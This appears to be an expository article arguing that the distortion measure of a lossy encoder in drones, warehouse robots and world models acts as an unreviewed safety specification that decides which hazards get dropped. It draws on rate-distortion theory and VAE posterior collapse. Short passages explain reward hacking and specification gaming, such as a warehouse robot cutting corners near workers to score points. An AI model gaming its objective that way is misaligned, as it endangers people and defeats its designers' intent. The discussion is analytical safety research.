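# The Distortion Measure of a Lossy Encoder as an Unstated Safety Specification

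## Lossy encoders, distortion measures and safety specifications

A lossy encoder turns an observation, such as a camera image, into a smaller description and discards the rest. Robots and other learning systems use such encoders because a full image is too large to plan with. Any later part of the system that works only from the smaller description cannot recover the discarded material. What the encoder discards depends largely on a formula that assigns a penalty to each kind of error, known in compression theory as the distortion measure.

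Kulkarni, Nguyen and Alexis (2023), in *Semantically-enhanced Deep Collision Prediction for Autonomous Navigation using Aerial Robots*, built a drone that flies through clutter without a map, using a depth camera whose pixels record distance instead of colour. A neural network compresses each depth image from 270 by 480 pixels, or 129,600 distances, into 128 numbers. A second network uses these numbers, together with the drone's speed and tilt, to predict which of a fixed set of short manoeuvres would end in a collision. It never receives the image itself, so if a thin branch hangs in front of the drone and the 128 numbers do not encode it, the second network cannot predict the crash.

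The team trained two versions of the compressing network, equal in size. The first was trained to minimize squared error across the image, with every valid pixel weighted equally. It reproduced large shapes well but missed thin obstacles. In training the second, the team weighted errors on pixels labeled "thin obstacle" at least fifteen times as heavily, provided the obstacle filled more than 40 pixels. On 2,239 simulated images, this cut the error on thin obstacles to about a quarter (from 89.5 to 22.1 in the paper's units) but raised the error over the whole image by 46 percent. Results on real images changed in the same directions, but by less. The team also tried a classical method that keeps only the 64 strongest frequency components of an image. Its error over whole simulated images was twice that of the first network, but its error on thin obstacles was slightly lower (82.1).

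These are reproduction errors, not crash rates. In flight, Kulkarni and colleagues compared the reweighted version with an older system that learned to predict collisions directly from the image, so we can't tell from those tests how often the plain version would have hit something. Del Cola, Karjalainen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests*, later tested the reweighted design in real boreal forest. Their encoder preserved a branch only a few pixels wide, which they say conventional networks of this type usually lose, and the drone completed 12 of 15 flights through the densest underbrush. They had also changed the steering, the depth clean-up and much else, so we can't tell how much the encoder contributed to that success.

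### Rate and distortion

The drone's first network is an **encoder**, which turns an observation into a smaller internal description called the **latent**. Later parts of the system receive only the latent unless they also read the observation. During training, a decoder reconstructs an approximation of the observation from the latent, and the difference between the original and the reconstruction supplies the training signal. The drone no longer needs the decoder after training.

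Two quantities describe how lossy an encoder is. The **rate** is the number of bits the latent may carry about the observation. The **distortion measure** is a function $d(x, \hat{x})$ that assigns a penalty to each pair of original $x$ and approximation $\hat{x}$, and so determines which errors matter and how much. The most common choice for images is squared error, $(x - \hat{x})^2$, summed over the pixels. A pixel that is off by 0.4 gets four times the penalty of one that is off by 0.2, but an error of a given size gets the same penalty on a power line as on a blank wall. For categorical data, the usual choice is Hamming error, which is 0 if the approximation matches the original and 1 if it does not. On a map whose squares are either "free" or "blocked", marking a free square as blocked and marking a blocked square as free both have a Hamming error of 1, even though the second mistake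 is much worse for a robot that drives by the map.

Charalambous, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the standard measures as task-agnostic for this reason. They give an example of the opposite case, in which a system that only has to name the object in a picture can tolerate a lot of pixel noise that squared error would penalize heavily.

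Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out the trade-off between rate and distortion in 1959. Its central object is the rate-distortion function:

$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat{x}\mid x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat{X})] \le D} I(X;\hat{X})$$

Here $X$ is the source, for instance the camera image, which varies randomly over time, and $\hat{X}$ is its approximation. The rule $p(\hat{x}\mid x)$ gives the probability of each approximation for each original, so it represents one possible way of compressing. $\mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat{X})]$ is the expected distortion under that rule, averaged over everything the source produces, and $D$ is the most distortion the designer will tolerate. The mutual information $I(X;\hat{X})$ is the number of bits by which knowing $\hat{X}$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. It is zero if the approximation is unrelated to the source. $R(D)$ is the least mutual information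 of any rule that keeps expected distortion at or below $D$. By Shannon's theorem, no method can reach distortion $D$ with fewer bits than $R(D)$, but methods that compress long runs of observations together can come arbitrarily close to it.

For a single normally distributed quantity with variance $\sigma^2$, under squared error, $R(D) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(\sigma^2/D)$ for any $D$ up to $\sigma^2$, and zero beyond. With a variance of 1, a tolerated error of 1/4 takes one bit and a tolerated error of 1/16 takes two. A tolerated error of 1 takes no bits, since the decoder can guess the average every time. An image contains many such quantities, and the distortion measure determines how the available bits are divided among them.

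Yang, Mandt and Theis (2023), in *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression*, note that $R(D)$ depends only on the data distribution and the distortion measure. The data distribution is a fact about the world, at least if the training data are representative, but the designer chooses the distortion measure.

For camera images nobody knows an exact formula for $R(D)$, and neural encoders approach the trade-off by training. They minimize a sum:

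$$\text{rate} + \lambda \times \text{expected distortion}$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how many bits a one-unit reduction in distortion is worth. A larger $\lambda$ gives more faithful copies but longer descriptions, and engineers usually train a separate network for each value they want. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder on a large set of example images, in small steps that lower the sum of the bit count and $\lambda$ times the distortion. Roughly, the encoder includes a detail in the latent if $\lambda$ times the resulting reduction in distortion exceeds the number of extra bits needed.

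The drone's encoder fits this pattern. It is a variational autoencoder, a network trained with noise added to its latent and a penalty for the latent's departure from a fixed reference distribution. As Yang and colleagues explain, the average penalty is an upper bound on the mutual information, so it serves as the rate, and the reproduction error serves as the distortion. In the drone's loss, the multiplier is on the rate term instead, which gives the same trade-off. When the team reweighted the thin obstacles, it changed $d$ but not the size of the latent.

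### World models

Many newer robots use their encoders to predict as well as to perceive. A **world model** is a learned model that predicts what follows from an action, usually by predicting future latents. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses the term more broadly for any learned representation that captures enough of an environment's structure, state or dynamics to help with understanding, prediction or decisions, and stresses that a model need not reproduce every detail. With a world model in the narrower sense, the encoder turns the current observation into a latent, the model predicts the latent that would follow each candidate action, and a planner picks the action with the best predicted outcome.

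Compression makes this practical. A planner may well compare 300 plans, each five steps long, which means 1,500 predictions before the robot moves. Predicting that many full images would be slow, and much of the computation would go into details like wallpaper and shadows. *TaskSense* (2026) argues for filtering images before they reach the latent because decisions typically depend on only a small fraction of an observation. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, goes further and argues that preserving more information does not in itself make a latent better. On this view, a good latent preserves what its role requires and discards what interferes. That seems right, but someone still has to decide what the role requires, usually by choosing a training objective.

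Some world models have a decoder and a written distortion measure. For one large family of them, *Latent Matters* (2026) splits the training objective into a distortion term and a rate term, much as in the drone's encoder. Other world models have no decoder and use latent prediction, in which the encoder and the predictor are trained together so that the predicted next latent matches the encoded next observation. Nobody writes down a distortion measure for these models, but their training objective implies one. It trades off some errors against others, since the latent keeps some differences between observations and loses the rest.

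Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, found a case in which a world model's latent effectively omitted an obstacle that was plainly visible in the camera images. They simulated a ball that a planner steers through a U-shaped maze, with one block in any of seven places, and trained the world model mainly by latent prediction. They then made 600 pairs of scenes. The two scenes in each pair differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one and led to a collision in the other. The median distance between the two latents of a pair was about a hundred-thousandth of the typical distance between latents from different pairs.

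Lack of capacity cannot explain this, because the latent had 192 numbers and specifying one of seven places takes fewer than three bits. A separate encoder with only 20 numbers, which the team trained on labels of safe and unsafe outcomes, kept enough information about the block for a safety check to tell the two scenes apart in 86 percent of pairs. The two encoders also had different architectures, and the result comes from one maze and one world model, so it does not support a general estimate of how often this happens. But it does suggest that a larger latent will not solve the problem when the training objective does little to reward keeping the obstacle.

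The block and the branch are both **hazards**, features of a situation that make harm likely if the system ignores them.

### Specifications and Goodhart's law

A **specification** is a statement, explicit or implied by the design, of what a system should achieve or preserve. It may be a sentence in a requirements document, such as a rule that a drone must stay two metres away from people. In machine learning it is often a reward function, a formula for scoring the system's behaviour, and the system is trained to make that score as high as possible.

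*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines **reward misspecification** as any case in which the reward used for training fails to preserve the true objective's order of preference. Suppose a warehouse robot earns one point for each parcel it delivers in an hour. It can take a slow route around the workers or a quick one that brushes past them. The warehouse's operators prefer the slow route, but the quick one earns more points. The formula counts parcels correctly but has no term for workers, and leaving a term out of a sum has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

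An added term can still have the wrong size or cover too little. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a 2022 classification of such errors by Pan and colleagues. In misweighting, the reward includes the right things in the wrong proportions. An ontological error uses the wrong quantity for a concept, and a scope error measures the right quantity over too narrow a range, such as near misses in only one aisle of the warehouse. Plain squared error on the drone's images looks most like misweighting, because it counts the branch but gives each of its pixels the same weight as a pixel of the wall behind it.

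A misspecified reward may do little harm until something optimizes it. **Goodhart's law** is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once it is optimized. Early in training, the warehouse robot probably gains points by learning not to drop parcels, which everyone wants. Once it has used up the easy gains, it can gain more only by cutting corners near people. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites Wang and Huang's proof of a related result, that an agent optimizing an evaluation signal with a finite number of dimensions must under-invest in the aspects of quality that the signal omits.

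Training an encoder also means optimizing against a formula that leaves things out. The distortion measure, written or implicit, may therefore be in effect a safety specification that nobody reviewed as one. It might not be, because designers can protect against a hazard elsewhere, with a second sensor or a separate encoder, and information about a large and common hazard may survive compression under almost any sensible measure. If the measure is a safety specification, the practical question is whether engineers could write it to preserve information about hazards, and how much other information the latent needs would be lost as a result.

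The drone is an encouraging precedent, though its designers had to know in advance what to protect. They labelled branches, rods and poles by hand in about 1,000 real images and took labels for another 21,000 from simulators. Any unlabelled hazard kept the ordinary weight of one.

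## How a distortion measure decides what an encoder drops

The drone's designers counted errors on thin obstacles at least fifteen times as heavily as other errors, and the encoder kept more of the branches. A weight of two might have changed nothing, and rate-distortion theory explains why. For simple sources, the theory gives an exact rule for how an ideal encoder divides its bits, and under that rule a feature below a cutoff gets no bits.

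### Reverse water-filling

Suppose an observation consists of several independent components, each normally distributed. Component $i$ has variance $v_i$, and the designer gives errors on it a weight $w_i$, so the distortion measure is

$$d(x,\hat{x}) = \sum_i w_i\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

Neighbouring pixels in an image tend to look alike, so their values are correlated. Engineers can convert them into uncorrelated components with principal component analysis, which finds the combination of pixels that varies most, then the one that varies most among what is left, and so on. Yang and colleagues note that for normally distributed data, this conversion followed by plain rounding is an optimal scheme of its kind. Fine detail usually ends up in the components with small variance.

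Let $b_i$ be the number of bits the encoder assigns to component $i$, and $D_i$ the mean squared error that remains. The formula for a single normal quantity, solved for the error, gives $D_i = v_i\,2^{-2b_i}$, so each additional bit cuts the error to a quarter. The encoder has $R$ bits in total, and the aim is to minimize the weighted error $\sum_i w_i D_i$.

Differentiating $w_i v_i\,2^{-2b_i}$ with respect to $b_i$ shows that a small increase in the rate of component $i$ lowers the weighted error by $2\ln 2 \cdot w_i D_i$ per bit. If this reduction is larger for one component than for another that has bits, moving a little rate from the second to the first lowers the total. At the best allocation, $w_i D_i$ must therefore be equal for all components that have any bits. If $t$ is this common value, each of these components has distortion $D_i = t/w_i$ and gets $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(w_i v_i/t)$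 bits.

For a component with $w_i v_i$ below $t$, this formula gives a negative number of bits, which is impossible. Such a component gets zero bits and keeps its full error $v_i$. The complete rule is

$$D_i = \min\!\left(\frac{t}{w_i},\, v_i\right), \qquad b_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{w_i v_i}{t}\right)$$

and $t$ takes whatever value makes the bits add up to $R$. More rate means a lower $t$.

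Engineers call this **reverse water-filling**, by analogy with a row of columns standing in a tank of water. Column $i$ has height $w_i v_i$, and the water is at level $t$. The encoder describes only the parts of the columns above the water, so it omits any column that is entirely submerged.

The rule is also used outside robotics. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2026), in *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II*, apply it to compressing the parameters of language models. Their $w_i$ measures how strongly the model's typical inputs magnify an error in direction $i$, and directions below the level get no rate. *SPECTRA* (2026) applies the equal-weight version to the data a language model stores about the text it has already read, and describes a zero-bit coordinate as dropped. For signals that vary over time, the components are frequency bands, and *Analog-to-Digital Compression* (2018) points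 out that at low rates the best possible code sends nothing about some of the weakest components. Dropping these components is good engineering in all three cases, because a small $w_i v_i$ means that the component hardly matters to the stated goal. But the derivation uses only the weight and the variance, and does not depend on what the component represents.

### A hazard with a variance of 0.25

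Suppose an encoder has 3 bits to describe three components with variances 16, 4 and 0.25. The first might be the overall distance from a drone to the scene in front of it, the second the slope of the ground, and the third the position of a thin cable, which is the hazard.

With equal weights, the level is $t = 1$. The first component gets $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 16 = 2$ bits and the second gets $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 4 = 1$ bit, which uses up the budget. The cable's variance, 0.25, is below the level, so the cable gets no bits and the decoder places it at its average position in every frame. The errors are 1, 1 and 0.25, for a total of 2.25. No other allocation of 3 bits gives a lower total.

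Now raise the weight on the cable and leave the other two at 1. The cable gets bits only once $0.25\,w$ exceeds the level of 1, so any weight up to 4 leaves the allocation exactly as it was. Above 4 the cable draws bits from the other two components:

| Weight on the cable | Level $t$ | Bits (distance, slope, cable) | Error on the cable | Total unweighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
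| 8 | 1.26 | 1.83, 0.83, 0.33 | 0.16 | 2.68 |
| 64 | 2.52 | 1.33, 0.33, 1.33 | 0.04 | 5.08 |
| 256 | 4 | 1, 0, 2 | 0.016 | 8.02 |

At a weight of 64, the root-mean-square error in the cable's position falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the error in each of the other two components rises from 1 to about 1.6. Between weights of 4 and 256, the weight must increase eightfold for the encoder to give the cable one more bit.

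Because of the threshold, a loss that weights the cable three times as heavily as everything else produces the same encoder in this example as a loss that weights everything equally. Someone inspecting the loss function for safety could therefore think it protects the cable when it doesn't. An engineer who tried a weight of 2, then 3, and saw no improvement might also wrongly conclude that weighting doesn't work.

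At a weight of 256, the encoder drops the slope of the ground entirely. If the slope was also a hazard, but nobody had labelled it as one, protecting the cable has hidden that hazard.

### Rare hazards

The cable is always there and varies only a little. Many hazards are the opposite, large but usually absent, such as a person stepping out from behind a shelf. Suppose such a hazard is present in 1 frame in 1,000, and the latent needs only to indicate whether it is there. Under Hamming error, a miss and a false alarm both cost 1. For a yes-or-no event with probability $p$ of at most one half, the rate-distortion function is

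$$R(D) = \max\{0,\ h(p) - h(D)\}, \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

for tolerances $D$ up to one half. The quantity $h(p)$ is the event's entropy, the average number of bits needed to report it without error.

Suppose hazards appear in 1 frame in 1,000 and the designer tolerates an error in 1 frame in 100, so $D = 0.01$. An encoder that reports "no hazard" in every frame needs no bits and misses every hazard, but its error rate is only a tenth of the allowed rate.

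Now suppose a miss has distortion $c$ while a false alarm still has distortion 1. Always reporting "no hazard" gives an expected distortion of $0.001\,c$ per frame, which stays within the tolerance until $c$ exceeds 10. The encoder doesn't have to use any bits up to that threshold. If a hazard appears in one frame in a million, the threshold is 10,000.

The encoder leaves the hazard out because reporting it earns nothing under the measure once the average distortion is low enough. Reporting it perfectly would take only $h(0.001) \approx 0.011$ bits per frame, or about 11 bits for every 1,000 frames. *Stochastic Chase Decoding for BMS Channels via Rate Distortion Theory* (2026), a paper on correcting errors in noisy transmissions, works out the case of many yes-or-no sources that share a single tolerance, and again finds a common water level. For hazards, this means that events rarer than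 the level get no bits, and more common ones get enough to bring their error rate down to it.

A fixed tolerance makes an encoder drop rare events more readily than the sum that engineers usually minimize in training, rate plus $\lambda$ times distortion. The sum has no threshold below which distortion is good enough. An ideal encoder that weights misses and false alarms equally starts to report the hazard once $\lambda$ exceeds $\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}$. Avoiding one error therefore has to be worth about 10 bits for a one-in-1,000 hazard and about 20 bits for a one-in-a-million hazard, so making the hazard a thousand times rarer only doubles the required value. This is because the bits used to report the hazard and the errors avoided by reporting it both arise mainly in the frames where it occurs. Yang and colleagues give the underlying fact that the best code for an event has a length of roughly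 the negative logarithm of its probability.

The same hazard, at the same frequency, can be nearly impossible to protect or need fairly few bits, depending on whether the designer wrote the requirement as a limit on average distortion or as a penalty per unit of distortion.

### Weights, data and rate

Designers can bring a hazard above the water level in three ways, and the side effects differ.

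Increasing a hazard's weight in the distortion measure moves bits to the hazard from everything else, as in the table. Designers can do this without collecting new data or enlarging the latent, but they have to identify the hazard first.

Changing the training data changes the variance $v_i$ rather than the weight $w_i$. Because the number of bits depends only on the product $w_i v_i$, a training set in which the cable's variance is 64 times as large leads to the same allocation as a weight of 64. For a rare hazard, engineers usually add more frames that contain it. If they raise its share from 1 frame in 1,000 to 1 in 50, always reporting "no hazard" is wrong 2 percent of the time, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.01, so the encoder must use about 0.06 bits per frame. The lowest-rate code that meets the tolerance still misses about half of the hazards, because missing half of them produces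 an error in only 1 frame in 100. Unlike a weight on the hazard alone, repeating a frame also repeats everything else in it, including the wall behind the person, and multiplies the frame's contribution to the rate as well as to the distortion.

The remaining option is to raise the rate. With equal weights, the encoder assigns no bits to the cable until the total passes 5 bits, because the error in each of the other two components must first fall to 0.25. An equally weighted encoder needs 9 bits to reach the cable error that a weight of 64 achieves with 3. Raising the rate does not require knowing the hazard in advance, so it also helps with hazards nobody has thought of, but it undoes much of the compression.

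Lowering the rate also raises the weight threshold. With only 1 bit in total, the level in the example rises to 4, and the cable needs a weight above 16 instead of 4. A weight of 10, which gives the cable some protection at 3 bits, therefore has no effect at 1 bit. An engineer who shrinks a latent to speed up planning can make a hazard weight ineffective without changing the loss, even if a colleague tested that weight on the larger latent.

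### What the theorem assumes

Reverse water-filling describes an ideal encoder for a source with known statistics. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy start by assuming that the weighting is fixed and known to both encoder and decoder, and they treat the limit as attainable when the number of components is large. Real training sets only approximate the world. A set of 1,000 independently drawn frames has a 37 percent chance of containing no example of a one-in-1,000 hazard, and giving a hazard more weight does not help if the training data contain no examples of it.

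The theorem also assumes normally distributed components. Among all sources with a given variance, these are the hardest to compress under squared error, so the rule can overestimate the bits needed for features that are rare but large. Suppose a hazard shifts its component by 16 units in 1 frame in 1,000 and leaves it at zero otherwise. The variance is about 0.26, almost the same as the cable's, so the Gaussian rule would drop it at $t = 1$. But reporting the hazard takes only 0.011 bits per frame and removes all of that error, or about 22 units of error per bit. An ideal encoder would keep it, because at the margin, bits spent on the other components remove only about 1.4 units each.

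That argument relies on fractions of a bit, which a code can achieve only by combining many frames or many features into one message. A robot has to act on each frame as it arrives. If the hazard needs its own code word in every frame, it takes at least one whole bit each time, rather than a fraction of one, as Yang and colleagues observe of any heavily biased coin.

Allocating only whole bits also raises the cable's threshold. If each component in the example must get 0, 1, 2 or 3 bits, and each bit still cuts the error to a quarter, the cable gets its first bit only when its weight is above 16. *SPECTRA* must handle this kind of rounding in practice because it gives whole numbers of bits to groups of coordinates.

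Some suboptimal codes keep some information about weak components that the optimal code would drop. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy analyse a code whose encoder knows which components matter but whose decoder does not. It loses at most 0.11 bits per component compared with the ideal, and it gives some bits to every component with a positive weight. Their formula would give the cable about 0.13 bits at equal weights and reduce its error from 0.25 to 0.21, which makes little practical difference. The sharp threshold is therefore a property of the optimal code, and a less specialized code may show a gradual decline instead.

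A real hazard also rarely corresponds to a single component. A branch in a depth image contributes a little to many principal components, some above the level and some below, so an encoder is more likely to blur or shorten the branch than to remove it entirely.

### How closely trained autoencoders follow the rule

The drone uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose link to rate-distortion theory is exact enough that the theory can predict a good deal about its behavior. The VAE's decoder treats each pixel as a predicted value plus normally distributed noise. Yang and colleagues show that minimizing squared error with a multiplier $\lambda$ amounts to fixing the variance of this noise, and that a larger $\lambda$ means less noise.

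*Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) solves the case in which the encoder and decoder are linear, so that each only forms weighted sums. The best linear VAE recovers the principal components of the data, except those whose variance is below the noise variance $\sigma^2$, which it cannot learn. This solution implies that each learned component, with variance $v_i$, keeps an error of $\sigma^2$ and uses $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(v_i/\sigma^2)$ bits, which is reverse water-filling with $t = \sigma^2$. *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) has the same cutoff in its closed-form solution, where the strength of each latent dimension contains the factor $\max(0,\ \theta_i^2 - \beta\eta^2)$. Here $\theta_i^2$ is the component's variance, $\eta^2$ is the decoder's noise variance and $\beta$ is an extra multiplier on the rate.

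The designer of a VAE therefore sets the water level directly, and the rate follows from it. With $t$ held at 1, a hazard weight of 64 gives the cable 2 bits without taking any from the other components, so the total rises from 3 bits to 5. The components compete again if the latent has too few dimensions. With only two dimensions, the cable is encoded only if it displaces the slope of the ground, which requires a weight above 16.

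Lucas and colleagues mention that many public VAE implementations fix the noise variance at 1 throughout training. This default sets the level below which features vanish, and the user may never have considered it.

A latent dimension has collapsed when it carries no usable information about the input, and researchers call this **posterior collapse**. The theory predicts more of it as the noise variance rises. Lucas and colleagues tested this on deep, nonlinear VAEs with 200 latent dimensions, trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. About 90 percent of the dimensions collapsed at a noise variance of 10, 27 percent at 1, 3 percent at 0.1, and none at 0.01. The pattern was less regular for VAEs with 500 dimensions trained on photographs of faces. The share of collapsed dimensions fell from 81 percent at a variance of 10 to under 3 percent at 1, then rose to 33 percent at 0.1 before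 reaching zero at 0.01.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, derived that the whole latent of a deep VAE should switch off once the water level, $\beta$ times the noise variance, exceeds the variance of the largest principal component. They predicted critical values of 1 for synthetic data, 23.78 for shrunken greyscale photographs and 22.15 for pictures of clothing, and in each case the trained networks collapsed at about that point. Their derivation covers only this total collapse. In their plots, individual dimensions appear to switch off one after another as the level rises, as reverse water-filling predicts, but they leave a theory of that for future work. The evidence is therefore weaker for partial collapse, which is where a hazard is more likely to disappear.

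Training can also lose information that the best trade-off would keep. In some runs, Lucas and colleagues let the network learn its own noise variance. With a starting variance of 10, the final variance was 1.32 and 74 percent of dimensions collapsed, compared with 1.19 and 23 percent for a starting variance of 0.01. The final variances were close, so the difference in collapse probably comes from training getting stuck early. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) reports a total collapse on CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. Training on plain rate plus distortion produced an encoder that mapped every state to the same latent, even states as different as a falling pole and a balanced one. Changes to the training procedure, including a gradual schedule for the loss terms, fixed this.

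A powerful decoder can cause collapse in a way that the Gaussian account doesn't cover. *λ-VAE* (2026) describes a VAE whose decoder predicts each pixel partly from neighbouring pixels. The decoder modelled the images from that context alone, and 378 of the 512 latent dimensions collapsed. This is a particular danger for a robot that discards the decoder after training, because good predictions from such a decoder are weak evidence of what the latent contains.

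An encoder can have collapsed dimensions without having lost a hazard. Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, trained 180 autoencoders of four types and found a clear split between active and collapsed dimensions in 96 of them. On handwritten digits, one VAE with 128 dimensions kept only about 11 active, while VAEs with 10 dimensions used all 10. In the linear theory, collapsed dimensions mean that no remaining component is above the level. If such an encoder has dropped a hazard, the level was too high, and adding dimensions will not recover the hazard.

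A collapsed dimension can still carry information. After correcting for scale, Clapham and colleagues recovered some facts about the image, including its class in certain models, from dimensions that are collapsed by every standard test. The signal is so faint that the noise a VAE adds to its latent in training would hide it, but a later network that receives the latent without the noise might detect it. This signal may not help recover a hazard that the encoder dropped, because the collapsed dimensions correlate with the active ones and may partly repeat the same information.

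Like the distortion measure, the standard tests for collapse have the weakness of averaging over frames. Lucas and colleagues count a dimension as collapsed if it barely responds to at least 99 percent of inputs. A dimension that responded only to a one-in-1,000 hazard would count as collapsed even if it worked perfectly. The other common test, which Clapham and colleagues trace to work from 2016, requires a variance of more than 0.01 across the data. The same dimension would fail that test unless its response to the hazard were larger than about 3 standard deviations of the latent's reference distribution. An engineer who pruned such "dead" dimensions to save space would remove the hazard from the latent and see almost no change in the average loss.

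## Why a distortion measure acts as a statement of values

The encoder that left out the cable optimized correctly, so anyone who objects to the result has to object to the weights or the budget. The argument that a distortion measure is a statement of values generalizes this point:

1. If the rate is too low to describe every observation exactly, some different observations get the same latent.
2. The distortion measure, together with the data and the rate, determines which ones.
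3. Any component that receives only the latent must respond in the same way to observations that share one.
4. So a designer who picks a measure also picks which situations the system will treat alike, and therefore which bad outcomes it will risk in order to avoid others.

### Merging a person with an empty aisle

Suppose a warehouse robot finds the aisle ahead empty in 50 percent of frames, blocked by a pallet in 20 percent, blocked by a parked trolley in 20 percent, and occupied by a person in 10 percent. *Synergy Makes Direct Perception Inefficient* uses the same four probabilities to illustrate Shannon's limit for exact coding, which here is 1.76 bits per observation. At any lower rate, some distinct messages must share a signal. If the robot's latent is a single bit, the four situations must share two values.

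Under Hamming error, the best decoder reports "empty" for one value and "pallet" for the other, and is wrong in 30 percent of frames. One such code groups the person with the pallet and the trolley, so the second value in effect means "something is there", while another groups the person with the empty aisle. Both have an expected distortion of 0.3 because every mistake counts as 1, so training on Hamming error gives no reason to prefer either. But if the planner drives on when the decoder reports "empty" and steers around anything else, the first code is harmless and the second sends the robot towards a person in 1 frame in 10.

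Any penalty above 1 for reporting a person as an empty aisle breaks the tie in favour of the first code, without raising the rate. But no such penalty helps if nobody appears in the training frames.

Marzen and DeDeo (2017), in *The evolution of lossy compression*, apply the same reasoning to animals. An animal can save perceptual effort by using one representation for both tigers and lions, but it should not mistake tigers for bushes. The paper's distortion measure is how much worse off the organism is when it confuses one state of its environment with another. The environment determines how bad each confusion is for an animal, but a designer has to decide this for a robot.

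Two situations can share a latent without harm when the same action suits both, as with the pallet and the trolley. The argument therefore applies only to differences that should change what the system does.

### Distortion as negative utility

Economists represent preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Someone who maximizes expected utility picks the option with the highest average utility, with each outcome weighted by its probability. An encoder's expected distortion is an average of the same form:

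$$\mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat{X})] = \sum_{x,\hat{x}} p(x)\,p(\hat{x}\mid x)\,d(x,\hat{x})$$

If $u(x,\hat{x}) = -d(x,\hat{x})$, the rule $p(\hat{x}\mid x)$ that minimizes expected distortion at a given rate also maximizes expected utility at that rate. The same is true for any utility of the form $u = b(x) - a\,d(x,\hat{x})$ with $a$ positive. The term $b(x)$ makes no difference because the encoder doesn't affect the state of the world, $x$.

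The conversion also works in the other direction, from utility to distortion. Subtracting the utility of each pair $(x, \hat{x})$ from the utility of the best available $\hat{x}$ for that $x$ gives a distortion measure that is zero for the best choice and positive for anything worse.

Mathematically, $\hat{x}$ can be an action instead of an image. *An Information-Theoretic Account of Semantic Interference in Word Production* describes work that treats an action policy as a communication channel from sensory input to motor output. The distortion measure then directly specifies how bad each action is in each situation, and the rate represents the computation required. The economist Christopher Sims introduced this connection under the name "rational inattention", although Shannon's original paper had already noted a link with control theory. When $\hat{x}$ is a reconstructed image, its utility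 is only a proxy, and possibly a poor one, for the utility of what the robot later does.

The multiplier $\lambda$ is also part of the value statement. Marzen and DeDeo define an organism's total penalty as $D + r/\beta$, where $r$ is the rate and $\beta$ measures how efficiently the organism processes information. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives $r + \beta D$, the sum that engineers minimize in training, with $\beta$ in place of $\lambda$. A designer who lowers $\lambda$ accepts more distortion for each bit saved.

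### What a measure commits its designer to

Every distortion measure implies that some differences don't matter. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), who compressed trained neural networks in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, call the choice of distortion measure critical. They chose the change in the network's loss on its training data over the distance between the old and new parameters. Under their measure, changing every parameter counts as no distortion if the loss stays the same. That suits their purpose of measuring a network's complexity, but two networks with the same average loss can fail on different inputs, and the measure ignores that difference too.

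A measure also determines how much one error counts against another. Suppose a branch covers 100 pixels of the drone's depth image, and erasing it makes each of those distances wrong by 1 metre. The total squared error is 100. An error of 10 centimetres on each of 10,000 pixels of wall, about 8 percent of the image, also adds up to 100. A designer who uses plain squared error has therefore agreed to erase the branch whenever doing so reduces the wall's squared error by more than 100 at the same bit rate, a trade few people would accept if someone described it to them.

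The third commitment is to averages. Standard rate-distortion theory limits the expected distortion, so one frame with an error of 1,000 counts the same as a thousand frames with an error of 1. A designer who thinks the single frame is worse can give it a higher penalty. But no finite penalty can express a rule such as "never lose a person, however rarely people appear". The previous section's threshold for $\lambda$ implies that, for any fixed penalty, the ideal encoder stops reporting the hazard if it is rare enough.

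### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

In 2018, Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind distinguished three levels of specification. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain them with a robot that moves a mug. The **ideal specification** is a hypothetical description of what the designer wants, for example that the mug arrives in time and nothing breaks. The **design specification** is the objective the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that penalizes slowness and rewards distance from other objects. The **revealed specification** is the robot's observed behavior after deployment.

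For the drone's encoder, the ideal specification might be to keep whatever affects which manoeuvres are safe. The design specification consists of squared error, the multiplier on the rate, the latent's size and the training images. The revealed specification includes erasing thin branches. This erasure fits what Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call specification gaming, behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome.

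The gap between design and revealed specifications matters for encoders because a written loss can be a poor guide to what an encoder keeps, as with the cable's weight threshold and the collapsed VAEs. Latent prediction has no written distortion measure at all. Someone who wants to know which errors a system treats as minor therefore has to look at the errors it makes.

### Inferring costs from errors

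Cognitive scientists have a method for this, which they developed for people. In rate-distortion theory, an optimal system that minimizes rate plus $\lambda$ times distortion, with rate in natural-logarithm units, confuses things with probability

$$p(\hat{x}\mid x) \propto p(\hat{x})\,e^{-\lambda d(x,\hat{x})}$$

so costly confusions are exponentially rarer than cheap ones. Sims (2018), in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, works backwards from the confusions to the costs. If $d$ is symmetric and correct answers cost nothing, the formula gives

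$$\lambda\,d(x,\hat{x}) = -\ln\sqrt{\frac{p(\hat{x}\mid x)\,p(x\mid\hat{x})}{p(x\mid x)\,p(\hat{x}\mid\hat{x})}}$$

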